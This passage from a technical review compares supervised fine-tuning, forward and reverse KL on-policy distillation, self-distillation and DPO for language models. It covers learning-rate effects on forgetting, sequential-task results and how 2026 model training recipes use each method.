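Llama students reached a best average accuracy of 73% when trained on the teacher's text and 72% when trained on their own. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model generated the text. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the average fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting, and the student learned the new skill almost as well.

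The gradients help explain why reverse KL is less reliable. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.001, 0.6 and 0.399. Both losses raise the first token's logit, but by very different amounts. The forward KL gradient has magnitude 0.70, the difference between the two probabilities. The reverse KL gradient is multiplied by the student's own probability, so its magnitude is only 0.008. A student can therefore hardly learn from reverse KL to produce tokens it almost never generates, which is one reason to begin with SFT.

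Training on the student's own text did help in two ways. Students that had learned Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from their own attempts scored 10 to 15 points higher on a harder version, although this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students picked up the Spanish almost completely in every condition except training on their own text with reverse KL, where they mostly kept to English. This supports the idea that SFT transfers the teacher's style along with its skill. It also suggests that on-policy sampling prevents the transfer of style only when combined with the right loss.

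These students were small and their reasoning was short, with teacher answers averaging about 100 tokens in the main experiments. On longer mathematics solutions, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best result, but that result comes from a single run.

Other evidence suggests that the harm from SFT depends on how it is tuned. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), mild SFT raised GSM8K accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with essentially no forgetting. Aggressive SFT lowered it to 42.0% and cut the MMLU score from 43.6% to 36.4%. A student trained by on-policy distillation from that damaged model outperformed it on both benchmarks, scoring 46.6% and 43.0%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* adds that scores on other kinds of task can fall early in SFT and recover with longer training, so short runs can exaggerate the harm.

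*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that many earlier studies used fixed settings or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task, and argues for tuning every method for both new-task performance and retention. The SDFT comparison has this weakness. Its learning rates ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the upper end is where Piskorz and colleagues' students forgot most. But the researchers selected SDFT's settings in the same way, so SDFT may at least be less sensitive to a high rate.

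The match between student and teacher probably matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on text from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen student. But only the Gemma student had already been through instruction training, so it may also have had more to forget.

### Self-distillation over several tasks

Learning tasks one after another is a harder test of forgetting, because small losses can add up. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on their three skills in sequence, SDFT kept the earlier skills while SFT lost them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Denser ≠ Better* when they used SDPO to train on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order.

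SDPO learned the first tasks faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Both methods trained on the student's own text, so training on that text isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The study didn't include SFT, which might have caused even more forgetting.

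The theoretical explanation is that training towards the informed model changes the student more than the task requires. Suppose a student gives three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first and third are correct. The smallest change that raises its success rate to 80% gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The two correct answers keep their original ratio, and the KL divergence from the old policy is 0.33. A model that has seen the first answer as the solution might instead give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its success rate is also 80%, but its divergence is 1.03. Wang and colleagues prove that this excess is never negative, and they expect more forgetting where it is large. A reward for correctness favours the smaller change because it is the same for every correct answer.

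How the teacher was updated also made a large difference, much as the choice of reference did for repeated DPO. SDPO's teacher is usually a slowly moving average of the student's recent weights. After mathematics training with a fast-moving average, the mean score on five tests was 65.3. It was 71.8 when the teacher changed by about the same total amount in occasional jumps and stayed frozen in between. A permanently frozen teacher gave 71.9, and replacing the teacher with the current student every ten steps gave 72.9. A moving teacher can copy the student's errors and reinforce them, and freezing it for a while slows this loop.

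### What 2026 training recipes use each method for

Developers of large models now use on-policy distillation mainly to combine specialist models into one student. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this practice to MiMo Flash V2, released in January 2026. Its developers first used SFT, then trained about six specialists for different domains, and finally trained one student on its own samples with all the specialists as teachers. The developers of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra did the same with ten or more specialists. They train the specialists separately because reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and agent tasks together tends to improve one ability at the expense of another.

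The specialists are usually no larger than the student. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they tend to be versions of the same base model. This should limit the style mismatch that hurt the students trained on Alpaca answers. GLM-5's developers use earlier versions of the model as teachers, to recover abilities that later stages of reinforcement learning weakened. Cursor trains its programming model Composer 2.5 with self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with a hint in its prompt.

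SFT is still the usual first stage, and it sometimes has a later role too. MAI-Thinking-1 was made by training three specialists with reinforcement learning, combining them through SFT on their reasoning traces, and then applying more reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5's published recipe is SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with no mention of on-policy distillation.

DPO has a smaller role. Lambert and Timbers list it between SFT and reinforcement learning for Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), but their short summaries of the 2026 recipes don't mention it. Index-1.9B's developers used it for writing, instruction-following and safety, where they found it easier to say which of two answers is better than to specify one correct answer. DPO improved writing and open-ended answers but left knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged. Their report appeared in 2026, but they compare their model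 with models from 2024 or earlier, so the recipe may be older.
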